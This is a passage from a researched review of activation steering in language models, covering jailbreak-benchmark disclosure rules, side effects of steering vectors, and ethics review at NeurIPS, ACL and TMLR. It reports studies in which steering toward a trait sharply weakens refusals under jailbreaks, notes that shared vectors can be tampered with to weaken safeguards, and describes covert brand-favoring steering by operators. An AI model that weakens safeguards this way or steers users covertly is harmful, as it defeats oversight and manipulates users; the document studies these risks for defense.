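MLCommons, a consortium that develops benchmarks for AI, runs one for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, set out its release rules. The public gets:

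- an overall grade for each model, and a measure of how much its safety falls under attack
- results for each type of harm and each category of attack, combined across models
- the scoring rubric and the error rates of the automated graders.

MLCommons withholds the attack prompts, the reusable templates and code, and the detailed configuration of the graders. It keeps complete records for authorized auditors and trusted researchers. So far, one of its member organizations has reviewed the attack code under this arrangement, which is useful but less independent than a review by an outsider.

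MLCommons also treats every disclosure as irreversible and judges materials by their worst realistic harm rather than their typical harm. For each type of harm, it considers how severe, widespread and reversible the damage could be, whether the content has a lawful use, how sophisticated the likely attackers are, and whether they mainly lack information or physical materials. It gave weapons of mass destruction special scrutiny, because the worst outcomes would be catastrophic and attackers need specialized knowledge.

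The principle about worst cases is stricter than calculating marginal risk from average harm. It suits weapons research, where one rare case could outweigh all the others, but as the only test for ordinary research it would justify withholding almost anything. In the worst realistic case for the deference vector, a companion app might encourage a sick customer to stop taking medicine. That is serious, but the developer of such an app would not lack information, which is a reason to publish anyway.

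MLCommons also withholds some material for reasons unrelated to attackers. One is that developers could train their models on published test prompts and get better grades without making the models safer. MLCommons also withholds each model's results for particular types of harm because its automated graders still make too many errors, and it can't yet give a margin of error that reflects them. Child-safety experts told MLCommons that results on child sexual exploitation would help organizations that respond to it, so MLCommons expects to publish them when its measurements are good enough.

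The Canadian AI Safety Institute gives similar advice but favors openness more strongly. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry and science department (ISED), says evaluators should be as transparent as possible by default and practice "selective disclosure" where details could enable misuse or spoil a test. It says the public should get enough to understand the results, while trusted organizations, such as government institutes, can receive more sensitive material under controls. The developer may need full details of a weakness to fix it.

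When evaluators withhold a dataset, the institute wants them to explain how they made and checked it, perhaps with artificial examples. It also advises them to analyze what readers could infer from what they publish. This second point is important for interpretability researchers because readers can recover a withheld vector from published code and training examples as surely as from a printed feature number.

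### When withholding weakens a claim

Secrecy also makes research harder to check. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue that the most consequential claims in AI safety are often the hardest to reproduce. They propose that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, set standards for claims that a highly capable model is safe enough or adequately protected. The standards would not force anyone to publish dangerous material, but researchers who withhold evidence would be expected to make narrower claims.

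The proposal has three levels:

| Who can examine the evidence | What the authors may claim |
|---|---|
| Everyone: the prompts, code and scoring rules are public | Ordinary empirical conclusions |
| A confidential panel or approved auditors, with a public summary | Strong conclusions, with qualifications |
| Nobody outside the authors' organization | Background only, and never that a model is safe enough to release |

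Most interpretability papers make no claim of this kind, but the principle applies well to them. By this standard, McGrath and colleagues could have reported their untested judgment that open SAEs added little risk as an opinion, but not as evidence that a release was safe. Goyal and Daumé can state their conclusions almost without qualification, because readers have the code and data to repeat the experiments.

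Their case also shows why it is hard to keep an easily made artifact secret while keeping the result reproducible. If a skeptical reader can rebuild a vector to check a paper, someone who wants to misuse it can too. Withholding the file protects people only if the vector is hard to rebuild, and then most readers can't check the result either. Authors who choose real secrecy can therefore expect to lose some credibility, and they can recover part of it by offering controlled access.

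Vishwarupe and colleagues respond to the objection that companies would just publish elsewhere. They argue that readers can learn something about a claim if the company can't show its evidence even to a confidential panel. This is a good answer for claims made to win public trust, though it won't make the evidence available. Capacity is a more practical problem, because their pilot would give confidential review to at most five papers per conference. Most steering researchers would still have to arrange access themselves. Answering emails from strangers and deciding whom to trust is a lot to ask of a small university team, and it favors applicants from well-known institutions.

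### Deciding on the deference vector

The team should publish the finding in full. App developers would learn that a model can become agreeable about facts as well as punctuation, and roughly when this happens. That warning is useful even to developers who never use the vector. The paper should give margins of error, as the Canadian institute recommends for almost all evaluations. In the institute's example, a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right might score from 74% to 89% on similar questions.

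The team should release the code with the training examples. The code is the most general part of the study, since it could build vectors for other traits from different examples. But the basic method is already public, so ordinary research code adds little to what people can already do, and it lets others check the result. There would be reason for caution if the program were the first of its kind or worked on any new model without any skill. The team should withhold a good share of the test questions, because a developer could train a model on published ones and make it look harder to sway than it is.

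The vector should be public too. Anyone with the code can rebuild it in an afternoon, and a rebuilt version would lack the tested range of strengths and the warning about false agreement. An official file with clear usage guidelines is probably safer than several unofficial ones. If the team is unsure, it can publish the paper first and the vector a few months later.

Feature labels need the most editing. A developer who trusts the label "Defers to the user" may amplify a feature that actually responds to apologies. The team should publish each label with the passages behind it and the result of steering with that feature alone. If the passages come from real conversations, the team should first remove names and other personal details, or replace the passages with invented ones.

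These decisions would change if the vector also made the model comply with more harmful requests, which is plausible for a vector that makes a model give way. Withholding only the file would then offer little protection, so the team would also have to leave out the training examples, the feature numbers and the labels that point to them. It could give these to the model's developer and a trusted tester, publish average results, and release the code with a different example, such as formal and casual speech. Other researchers could then check that the method works, but the team would have to present the sensitive result more cautiously until someone independent had examined it.

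## What should be checked before steering is used in a product?

Suppose the makers of the writing app install the deference vector to stop their model from arguing with novelists about commas. The vector worked in the university team's tests, but the makers still need to know what else it will change. Experiments from 2026 suggest that a steering vector usually changes several other behaviors, and that people can't reliably guess which ones from the vector's name.

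### Why one vector changes several behaviors

A steering vector made by subtracting one set of activations from another captures every consistent difference between the two sets of examples, including unintended ones. For example, if a vector is made from deferential and argumentative replies, and the deferential ones are also shorter, it will make the model's replies shorter as well as more deferential.

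Better examples can prevent some of these accidents, but the directions for two behaviors may also overlap inside the model. Let v be a steering vector and d the direction for some other behavior, both of length one. Adding αv moves the activations along d by:

shift along d = α(v · d)

The term v · d is the cosine similarity of the two directions. It is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Suppose the deference direction has a similarity of −0.2 with a direction for checking facts. Steering toward deference then produces a shift along the fact-checking direction of −1 at α = 5 and −4 at α = 20. A side effect that nobody notices at low strength may therefore matter at high strength.

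Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) suggest in *SteeringSafety* that the overlap comes from superposition, since a model can't place more concepts at right angles to each other than its activations have dimensions. They did not test this hypothesis.

The formula also covers only the layer where the vector is added. Later layers process the altered activations and can produce effects that the similarity doesn't predict. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, found that steering Gemma 3 4B toward thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more often, while steering it toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The similarity between the two directions is the same in both cases, so it can't predict these opposite effects. In their experiments, the best similarity measure explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

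### A pirate describes a galaxy

In a 2024 demonstration, McGrath and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B about the Andromeda Galaxy while turning up a feature for pirate speech. Claude then scored each answer from 0 to 100 on how coherent and pirate-like it was.

| Strength | The answer |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | A few elements of pirate speech |
| About 0.5 | The style shifts fully and the score rises sharply |
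| 0.6 | Most facts are correct, but the galaxy's size is wrong |
| 1 | Many facts are wrong, with some quantities in nautical units such as knots |
| 1.4 | Every factual claim is wrong, but the score is still high |

The grader scored correctly by its instructions, which did not include checking facts. A company that relied on this score could deploy the vector at 1.4 and believe it was working very well. McGrath and colleagues suggest grading factual accuracy separately, but warn that automatic grading may have other undiscovered problems. They also don't know how steering damages a model's recall of facts.

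These numbers come from one feature and one question, so they don't carry over to other vectors. The order of events is more useful. The intended effect was complete by about 0.5, and nearly everything the model lost after that came with no further increase in the effect.

### How common are side effects?

Ong and colleagues measured side effects more systematically. They defined 67 behaviors, such as conciseness, initiative and explanation depth, and tried to build a vector for each in three open-weight models. Between 47 and 52 vectors per model reliably changed the behavior they were built for. The researchers tested each of these at five strengths that kept the text coherent, and had another AI model score every answer on all 67 behaviors.

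A typical vector changed about 22 to 33 other behaviors. Most changes were modest, with a median of 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4, although the largest on Gemma 3 4B exceeded a full point. Random vectors changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, so the side effects weren't just noise. A single pattern, the model becoming more elaborate or more terse, accounted for about 64% of the variation. The makers of the writing app should therefore check early whether the deference vector changes the length and detail of answers.

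The researchers also tried to use the unsteered model to forecast the side effects of steering. They correctly predicted whether a major side effect would strengthen or weaken a behavior in 68% to 78% of the cases they flagged. A company could use these forecasts to decide what to test first, but they are wrong too often to replace the tests.

Siu and colleagues concentrated on behaviors related to safety. They applied five steering methods to Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with the aim of reducing refusals, hallucinations or bias. They then used 18 datasets to measure nine areas, including reasoning, moral judgment and flattery. Their measure of side effects, which they call entanglement, is:

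entanglement = √(average of (score with steering − score without)²)

The average covers every dataset outside the area the vector was meant to change. If three datasets don't move and a fourth moves by 20 points, the entanglement is 10. A moderate figure can hide a serious change on one dataset, so the individual results matter more.

Reasoning hardly changed, with entanglement below 2% in every case. Social behaviors, which include flattery and brand preference, got worse by as much as 76%. They worsened most consistently when the researchers suppressed refusals, which few ordinary products would do. Suppressing refusals also reduced moral judgment by up to 26%.

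The results for hallucinations are more relevant to products, since many companies would like to reduce hallucinations. Steering against them moved the models' political views by up to 25% to the right or 28% to the left, depending on the model. A company that wanted a customer-service bot to invent fewer facts would have little reason to test the bot's politics, and a standard reasoning test would probably show no problem.

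### Ordinary safety tests can miss a loss

Many models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as one asking how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Goyal and Daumé used steering to reduce this overcaution, then checked the models' general ability and whether they still refused plainly harmful requests, both with and without a jailbreak. They tested five methods on four models. In the main experiment, the training data also included harmful requests that the model should still refuse.

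Steering did fairly well on the first two checks but not on the third. With the simplest method, Llama 3.1 8B answered 92% of the harmless requests, up from 84%. Its safety score fell only from 0.97 to 0.93 on plainly harmful requests, but from 0.55 to 0.27 under jailbreaks. Scores under jailbreaks fell in all 20 combinations of model and method, by between 0.05 and 0.30. A company that tested only plainly harmful requests would have missed most of the loss in safety.

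Goyal and Daumé found a similar problem after steering models to follow a supplied document when it contradicted what the models had learned in training. The steered models still answered well from memory when they had no document, but irrelevant text misled them more easily. This would matter for a product that searches a company's files, because searches often return irrelevant pages.

A vector for reducing refusals predictably reduces some that the model should keep. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, therefore audited vectors for traits with no obvious link to refusal, such as openness and self-awareness. They tested six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and measured how often each gave an unsafe answer to a harmful request. Depending on the trait and the model, steering raised this rate by as much as 57 percentage points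 or lowered it by as much as 50. Without jailbreaks, the change was usually under 15 points.

It was hard to guess whether steering would make the models more or less safe. Steering toward coordinating with other AIs made them safer on this test, even though it sounds risky. Another concern is refusals, since one vector lowered the rate of unsafe answers but sharply raised the rate at which models refused harmless requests.

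Li and colleagues examined whether a steering vector's effect on safety could be explained by its similarity to the direction that a model uses to represent refusal. In one of their test conditions, this similarity explained at least 85% of the variation in the effect for every model except the smallest. This suggests a quick check in which a company would measure the similarity and skip the safety tests if it is close to zero.

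A strongly negative similarity to the refusal direction is a good reason for extra tests, but low overlap is not evidence that a steering vector is safe. When Li and colleagues removed the overlapping part from their vectors, the effect on safety typically shrank by only 15% to 25%, so most of the effect didn't depend on the overlap. Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between similarity to the refusal direction and the measured effect on refusal, even though one of their models, Qwen 2.5 7B, was also in the audit. The two groups used different prompts and measures, which may explain the disagreement.

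### Repairing the vector

The incomplete repair led two members of the audit team to look for a better one. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, let an algorithm find which part of the vector to remove instead of assuming that it was the known refusal direction. For a direction r of length one, the repaired vector is:

v* = v − (v · r)r

The algorithm chooses r to restore the model's refusal of harmful requests. The repaired vector must keep nearly all of its intended effect and must not make the model refuse more harmless requests.

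Li and Kasneci tested the repair on vectors for three traits under seven conditions, including three types of jailbreak that the algorithm had not seen. The table gives the average percentage of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer:

| Model | No steering | Original vector | Repaired vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 24.5 | 35.0 | 15.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 9.0 | 26.8 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 | 12.5 | 2.3 |

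The repaired vectors kept about 88% of the intended effect on the larger Qwen model and slightly strengthened it on the other two models. Steering with them raised the refusal rate on harmless requests that sound risky by at most 3.2 percentage points.

These results are good evidence that much of the safety loss can be separated from the intended effect, but the separation depends on the constraints. In a test on Llama 3.1 8B, false refusals rose by 13.2 points without the constraint on them and by about 50 points without either constraint. Li and Kasneci also chose the three traits that were easiest to steer, and their largest model had 14 billion parameters. The repair can't fix weaknesses a model already had. The smaller Qwen model still gave unsafe answers to almost a sixth of the harmful requests.

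A company can also reduce side effects by steering less often. Siu and colleagues tested conditional steering, which adds the vector only when a prompt resembles the kind it is meant for. This usually gave a better balance between intended effects and side effects. It worked poorly for bias because prompts about bias were too similar to ordinary ones, so the vector was added when it shouldn't have been. Conditional steering could be easier in the writing app, which could steer only while someone is editing and not when they ask a factual question.

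### Checks for the writing app

Developers should first write down what the steering vector is meant to do, so that testers can tell success from side effects. For example, the purpose might be to make the model accept a writer's choices about style without agreeing with false statements. "Make the model more deferential" would be too vague a goal, because a model that agreed that 7 × 8 is 54 would also meet it.

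Developers should then try a prompt, because the app doesn't need a steering vector if a sentence of instructions is enough. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 ways of changing the behavior of two Gemma 2 models, using 15 measures. None of the activation-steering methods produced a stronger intended effect than a well-written prompt without also causing more side effects. But the strength of steering can be adjusted, and some methods could push a behavior further than the prompt did.

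If they still want to steer, they should run the same requests with steering off, with the prompt, and with the vector at several strengths. The results might look like this (all the numbers are invented):

| Percentage of test requests where the model | Off | Prompt | Vector at 0.3 | Vector at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts a choice of style | 40 | 80 | 88 | 97 |
| Agrees with a false statement | 2 | 3 | 4 | 31 |
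| Refuses a harmful request | 98 | 98 | 97 | 90 |
| Refuses a harmful request with a jailbreak | 75 | 74 | 66 | 41 |
| Refuses a harmless request | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

A strength of 0.6 is clearly too high, though the makers would have chosen it if they had measured only the first row. The choice between the prompt and 0.3 is closer, but eight more accepted commas out of a hundred hardly seem worth eight more failures under jailbreaks. The makers could reasonably use the prompt, or repair the vector and test it again.

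The number of requests also matters. A model that gives no unsafe answers to 100 harmful requests could still have a true failure rate of about 3%, because a model with that rate has nearly a 5% chance of passing all 100 (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048). Goyal and Daumé used 2,500 requests for their jailbreak test. Small companies may not manage that many, but they can at least report how many they used. They should also expect some false alarms. If they check 60 behaviors and flag any change that noise alone would produce at most one time in 20, they will flag about three even if steering changed nothing.

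Some test prompts should differ from the examples used to build the steering vector. When Yang and colleagues prompted models in languages missing from the training examples, the intended effect often survived, but the answers became less fluent and less relevant. Some prompts should also cover unrelated subjects. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) concerns cases in which steering toward one narrow kind of bad behavior also produces other kinds. The ethics section of *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) recommends task-specific safety checks and tests for unintended changes in any practical steering system.

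The makers should set a maximum strength in the software, leaving a margin below the point where factual accuracy or refusals start to get worse. Siu and colleagues normally rejected any setting that changed the model's responses to ordinary prompts too much. When they removed this filter, side effects often more than doubled. A maximum applies only to a particular vector, model and tool, because scales differ. Pirate speech was complete at a strength of about 0.5, while the vector for casual speech in Gemma 2 was used at strengths up to 100.

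After launch, the app could answer a small random sample of requests both with and without steering, show the user one answer and compare the two. This would reveal side effects on real requests, which pre-launch tests can't fully anticipate. The company should tell users that it samples their text, and delete the samples once it has compared them. A sudden change in refusals, answer length or complaints in one language would be a reason to look more closely.

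Setting the steering strength α to zero switches steering off and immediately restores the model's original computation. The company should still practice switching it off, because the rest of the product may depend on the steered behavior. Replies written under steering also remain in the conversation and can influence later ones, so a serious problem may call for starting a new conversation.

Finally, the company should record who made the vector, from which examples, for which version of the model, and at which layer, along with the test results. Without this record, nobody can tell whether the tests still apply after a model update. Crisostomi, Minut and Masi show in *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* that someone can tamper with a shared vector so that it weakens a model's safeguards while still having its advertised effect. A digital fingerprint can confirm that the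 file hasn't changed since publication, but not that its maker was honest, so a downloaded vector needs the same tests as any other.

### Steering that serves the operator

A vector can pass all these tests and still serve a purpose that is bad for users. Strad, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a demonstration of Ember, an earlier Goodfire product. The software detected when the model's feature for beverages became active, then inserted an ordinary text prompt advertising Coca-Cola.

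An operator could instead use a vector that favors one brand. This would be harder to discover than a written instruction, which the model could repeat or an auditor could find. Suppose an assistant recommends a certain soda in 10 of every 100 conversations about drinks, and a vector raises this to 30. The vector now causes two-thirds of the recommendations, but each one looks like an ordinary suggestion. Users never see the unsteered answers, so only the operator can easily compare the two.

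An operator might also favor a brand by accident, since Siu and colleagues found that brand preference was among the social behaviors most vulnerable to side effects. Any company whose model recommends products should therefore test for brand preference, even if the vector has nothing to do with shopping.

It is less clear when companies should tell users about steering. Companies already shape their models through training and hidden prompts, and if they announced every adjustment, people would soon ignore the notices. A vector that makes answers shorter hardly needs one. Users have the same interest in knowing about a paid recommendation whether it comes from a vector or a prompt.

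A better test is whether the steering gives someone else's interests more weight than the user would expect. If an advertiser pays for the soda vector, the operator should label the recommendation where it appears, because few people will read about it in the terms of service. The deference vector is harder to judge. A novelist who wants the comma back will welcome it, but one who asks whether the third chapter is any good may want an honest answer. The app could offer a setting called "Defer to me on style", which would tell users about the steering and let them turn it off.

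Telling users that a model is being steered isn't always enough. If a companion app steered its model to discourage lonely customers from leaving, a label would do little for the people who most needed protection, so the operator shouldn't use the steering vector at all.

### What the EU AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act bans some manipulation outright. Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a German regulator's guide to the Act, explains that several conditions must all hold:

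1. Someone sells, puts into service or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The aim or the effect is to materially distort people's behavior.
4. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban can apply even without intent to manipulate. An operator therefore couldn't defend itself by saying the harm was a side effect of steering.

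The ban's harm condition probably excludes the soda vector, since buying a different drink rarely does anyone significant harm. The ban would be much more likely to cover a vector that kept a problem gambler betting. It therefore leaves much hidden advertising to other laws, such as consumer protection law.

The Act also determines who must document and test a model after someone changes it. The developer of a general-purpose model has duties as its provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a company that modifies the model takes on those duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a law firm's guide, describes this threshold as a rule of thumb for whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

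Steering comes nowhere near the threshold. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and running a model takes roughly two. Suppose a developer trained a model on 8 trillion tokens, and someone builds a vector from 200 runs of 1,000 tokens each:

(2 × 200,000) ÷ (6 × 8,000,000,000,000) ≈ 0.000000008

This is less than a hundred-millionth of the original computing power, yet vectors that took about this little computing power to make caused the safety losses in the experiments. Computing power is a poor measure of how much a company has weakened a model's safeguards, though it is a reasonable measure of how much the company has added to the model's abilities. It is also unclear whether adding a vector counts as modifying the model, since the parameters stay the same.

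Someone may still need to update the model's documentation. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by another law firm, Orrick, points out that neither the Act nor the Commission's guidelines settle who is responsible when a modification is too small to create a new model. The original developer may not know that the vector exists.

The rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, depend less on computing power. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. If the writing app's makers sold their steered model as a tool for ranking job applications, the new purpose could make them the provider, even if the vector was small. An employer that added a vector to a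 hiring tool it had bought would become the provider if the vector counted as a substantial modification.

That question isn't settled yet. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a June report from the think tank CERRE, says that the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification and on how responsibilities are divided between companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that an amending law took effect on July 27 and postponed the high-risk obligations, which CERRE expects to apply from late 2027 or 2028. Companies that add steering before then would benefit from keeping their test results with steering on and off, because a regulator, a customer or the model's developer may later ask what the vector changed.

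## Who reviews this research, and does review change what is released?

Researchers who publish a steering vector rarely need anyone's approval, though a company that builds steering into a product may one day have to show its tests to a regulator. Ethics review, an assessment of a study's possible harms by people other than its authors, mostly happens at conferences and journals, when the study is finished and often already online. Reviewers can get authors to add warnings and explain their choices, but it is much less clear whether they change what people can download.

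### Why university boards rarely see it

Universities have boards, called institutional review boards (IRBs) in the United States, that approve research on people before it begins. The university team studied only a model and had no human participants, so such a board would not review whether the team should release its deference vector, which makes a model give way to its users.

If the team later asked twenty novelists to write with the steered model, the board would then step in to protect them. It would ask whether the novelists had agreed to take part, what the team would pay them and who could read their drafts. It would have no reason to ask how the vector might be used in a companion app a year later, and under US federal rules, these boards are not supposed to consider the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings.

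An institutional review board (IRB) approves every experiment that the machine learning conference NeurIPS (2026) runs on its own peer review, because the subjects are people. One experiment planned for 2026 lets reviewers use an AI model on some papers but not on others. A submitted paper on weakening a model's refusals usually does not need IRB approval, because it does not study people.

ACL Rolling Review, a shared review service for language technology conferences, warns authors that they may still need to discuss a study's effects on society even if a review board has approved it.

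Review boards are also largely absent from research with more obvious dangers. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) audited 54 papers that present AI agents for hacking into computer systems, and none reported a full board review. Happe and Cito thought nine of the papers might have needed one, in some cases only because the agent reached its target over the public internet and could have hit someone else's system by accident. Another paper reported an ethics screening, which found that no board had to be involved.

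A university could expand its review board's responsibilities to cover misuse. The timing would be good, since boards act before a study starts. But the members would have to judge whether a technique is likely to work on next year's models, which even interpretability researchers find hard to predict. A university board also has no authority over companies or independent researchers.

### What NeurIPS asks of authors

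Conferences ask about misuse. Under the NeurIPS Code of Ethics, authors who release a model with a high risk of misuse should include safeguards, such as a code of conduct that users must accept. Authors who expose a security flaw in a system should follow the owner's disclosure procedures. All authors should give enough information for others to reproduce their results.

The deference team could meet all of these expectations by publishing everything with clear usage guidelines. The expectations are harder to reconcile if the vector also makes the model comply with harmful requests more often, because the information that lets a skeptic check the result would also let someone misuse the vector.

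NeurIPS's rule about security flaws fits hosted models better than open-weight ones, whose developers can't fix copies that people have already downloaded. NeurIPS also doesn't define a security flaw, so authors can reasonably disagree about whether a way to weaken refusals counts as one.

Another rule prohibits circulating research that "builds upon or facilitates illegal activity". NeurIPS evidently doesn't interpret this as strictly as it could, to cover any paper on weakening safeguards, because it published Arditi and colleagues' paper on refusal in 2024.

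The NeurIPS checklist doesn't require authors to release code, but they must offer a reasonable way to check the results, such as detailed instructions or access to a hosted model. A team could therefore withhold a risky vector and offer controlled access without breaking the rules. But NeurIPS also warns that reviewers will view a paper unfavorably if its authors admit it isn't reproducible, and it attaches no similar warning to the question about safeguards. This gives authors who worry mainly about acceptance more reason to release too much than too little.

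### How a paper reaches an ethics reviewer

In 2026, the process at NeurIPS worked roughly like this:

1. The authors submitted an anonymous paper with a checklist that included questions on ethics, negative impacts and safeguards.
2. If a reviewer suspected a violation of the Code of Ethics, they could flag the paper. So could the area chair, who oversees a paper's review.
3. Ethics reviewers, who took up to five papers each, commented on the risks and recommended ways to reduce them.
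4. The authors read the comments and could respond.
5. The ordinary reviewers and the area chair considered the comments when they decided whether to accept the paper.

At NeurIPS, the program chairs who run the review process, not the ethics reviewers, can reject a paper on ethical grounds in extreme cases, however good the science is. NeurIPS (2026) describes such rejections as rare in its call for ethics reviewers. In past cases, the authors received substantial guidance and an invitation to revise and resubmit.

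Ordinary reviewers may have more influence than ethics reviewers, because they score the paper. On the six-point NeurIPS scale for 2026, the two highest scores are for papers with no unaddressed ethical considerations, and poor handling of ethics is one example of a reason to give the two lowest. An ethics reviewer who persuades the ordinary reviewers that a release is careless could affect the decision. NeurIPS also tells reviewers to reward authors who are open about possible harms, which should make authors less afraid to mention them.

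Most ethics review happens only if somebody flags the paper. Conferences choose reviewers largely for their technical knowledge, and a reviewer who is checking the mathematics of a steering method may not think about who will download the code. As a hypothetical example, suppose a paper has four reviewers, each with an independent 20% chance of noticing a problem with the planned release. The chance that at least one notices is 59% (1 − 0.8⁴). If a reassuring checklist answer lowers each reviewer's chance to 10%, the combined chance falls to 34%. The wording of a checklist can therefore matter even when ethics reviewers are careful.

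A bigger problem is that ethics review can start after a paper is already public. NeurIPS scheduled its main ethics review for July 6 to 20, 2026, with an emergency period from July 22 to August 13, but it lets authors post a paper publicly before or during review so that they can establish when they did the work and share it promptly. If the deference team had posted its paper, code and vector on May 1, people could have downloaded them for 66 days before the ethics review began. A reviewer could still have asked for a better warning or a clearer license, but advice to withhold the vector would have come too late.

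NeurIPS can investigate a violation even after the conference, revoke a paper's status as a publication and inform the authors' institutions. Those penalties could discourage careless releases, but they don't recover files that have already been released.

Authors can avoid the timing problem by submitting the paper for review before posting it publicly, and notifying the developer when they submit. Much of the review would then take place during the 60 to 90 days of notice that Lent and colleagues recommend. They would give up the chance to show publicly that they had the result first, which is a real disadvantage in a fast-moving field.

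### A checklist question that steering papers can skip

NeurIPS asks in its checklist whether authors describe safeguards for "responsible release of data or models that have a high risk for misuse". Its examples are pretrained language models, image generators and scraped datasets. A steering study usually releases none of these. It uses models that anyone can already download and adds code, a vector or an SAE.

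Three steering papers include experiments that weaken refusals. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) examines why steering vectors sometimes push a model the wrong way. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues, 2026) presents a form of steering that adapts to each activation. *Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) replaces the usual addition of a vector with a rotation.

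| Paper | What the authors release | Do they discuss negative impacts? | Do they count code as a new asset? | Safeguards for release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azizi and colleagues | Code and evaluation data, promised on acceptance | Yes | No | Not applicable |
| Abdullaev and colleagues | Code | Yes | Yes | Not applicable |
| Vu and Nguyen | Code and other artifacts | Yes | Yes | Not applicable |

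Azizi and colleagues answered "not applicable" to the NeurIPS question about releasing models and data that could be misused. They explained that they release no new pretrained models or scraped datasets, which is true. But under the instructions, "not applicable" means that a paper poses no risk of this kind, and in their previous answer they had said that their findings could help people get past a model's safeguards. Vu and Nguyen, whose paper NeurIPS accepted in 2025, also answered the question as worded, writing that their paper releases no data or models and "hence poses no such risks".

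In their answers about new assets, authors disagree on how to classify code. Abdullaev and colleagues listed their code as a new asset, which they had to document, but did not treat it as something that might need safeguards.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, the SAE paper mentioned at the start, gave the same answer about responsible release. All four papers therefore gave that answer, but the sample is small and not random. It shows that authors can skip the question, but not how often they do.

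It also doesn't show that any of these releases was a mistake. Vu and Nguyen worked with public models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, and other ways to steer such models were already well known, so their code may well add little risk. But the checklist gives authors no reason to make this argument, so reviewers never get to examine it.

NeurIPS could fix much of this by replacing "data or models" with "any artifact" and asking what the release lets people do that they couldn't do before. The deference team might answer that its vector saves an afternoon of work, that a prompt has much the same effect, and that it found no drop in refusals in its tests. A reviewer could check each claim. Answering would take the authors a few minutes, since they should already have considered the question before uploading the file.

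### Two other approaches

ACL Rolling Review comes closer to closing this gap, although it based its checklist largely on an earlier NeurIPS one. It asks authors to discuss potential risks in every submission, and its guidance covers technology that works as intended, gives wrong results, or is misused. It counts code among a study's artifacts and asks authors to specify the intended use of any artifact they create. The deference team would therefore have to say what its vector is for, even though it had released no model.

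ACL Rolling Review lets authors answer "no" if they explain why, and a "no" is not by itself a reason for rejection. This makes honest answers more likely. But the venue can reject a submission without full review if the authors systematically leave out both the relevant sections and explanations. In effect, it enforces the requirement to explain much more strictly than any particular choice about release.

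When a paper introduces an attack, the machine learning journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) expects authors to also offer defenses or other ways to reduce the harm, as is usual in computer security, because a new attack might help malicious people. Reviewers judge the depth of this discussion, though TMLR too reserves rejection on ethical grounds for rare cases.

Azizi and colleagues come fairly close to meeting the standard that every attack should have a matching defense. They describe a weakness and offer a correction to steering vectors that they say can strengthen refusals. A company could apply the correction to a model it hosts, but someone who wants to weaken an open-weight model can leave it out. Requiring every paper to meet this standard would therefore block some useful papers about open models, or encourage authors to present weak defenses as strong ones.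 It would be better to let authors say plainly that they know of no defense.

TMLR advises authors to replace a questionable application if it isn't essential to the paper. In its example, an image classifier that sorts people by ethnicity could sort birds instead. Steering researchers can often do the same by demonstrating a general method on formal and casual speech. But a study of how refusals work has to examine refusals, so some of the most sensitive papers have no substitute application.

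TMLR also acknowledges that harm often comes from the combined progress of many papers, so it is hard to attribute to any one of them. The same problem arises in the marginal-risk example, where twenty papers each enabled five more people. A reviewer who sees one paper at a time can judge what that paper contributes but can't easily see the total.

### Do authors act on the risks they describe?

A better checklist would help only if thinking about a risk leads authors to act on it. In some steering papers, authors already discuss the risk without acting on it. In *Steering by Influence*, Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026) call steering "inherently dual-use" and note that people could use the same techniques to bring out undesirable behavior. They make all their code public, and their ethics statement mentions no safeguards for it. They may have had good reasons, since they tested models of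 only two to three billion parameters and one of their main aims was to make text less toxic, but the statement doesn't give any.

Happe and Cito measured this gap in research on hacking agents. They found 35 peer-reviewed papers through a database search and another 19, mostly available only as preprints, by following citations to two early papers in the field. They scored each paper on eleven aspects of ethics reporting, drawn from a set of research-ethics principles and the 2026 rules of six security conferences. One author scored the papers and discussed difficult cases with the other. Two AI models also scored them, and the authors reviewed every disagreement.

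Of the 54 papers, 31 mentioned that someone could misuse the work, but only eight reported a concrete countermeasure. Forty-nine described safeguards for the experiment itself, such as running the agent in an isolated environment, but these don't protect anyone from a person who later downloads the agent.

Half of the papers released code or the agent's prompts. Happe and Cito classed the other half as withholding them, although only four of those 27 papers gave security reasons or restricted access. The remaining 23 didn't mention whether the code was available. Their authors may have been cautious, but they may also have been busy or had no plans to share it.

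| Number of papers that | Released code or prompts (27) | Did not (27) |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned misuse | 19 | 12 |
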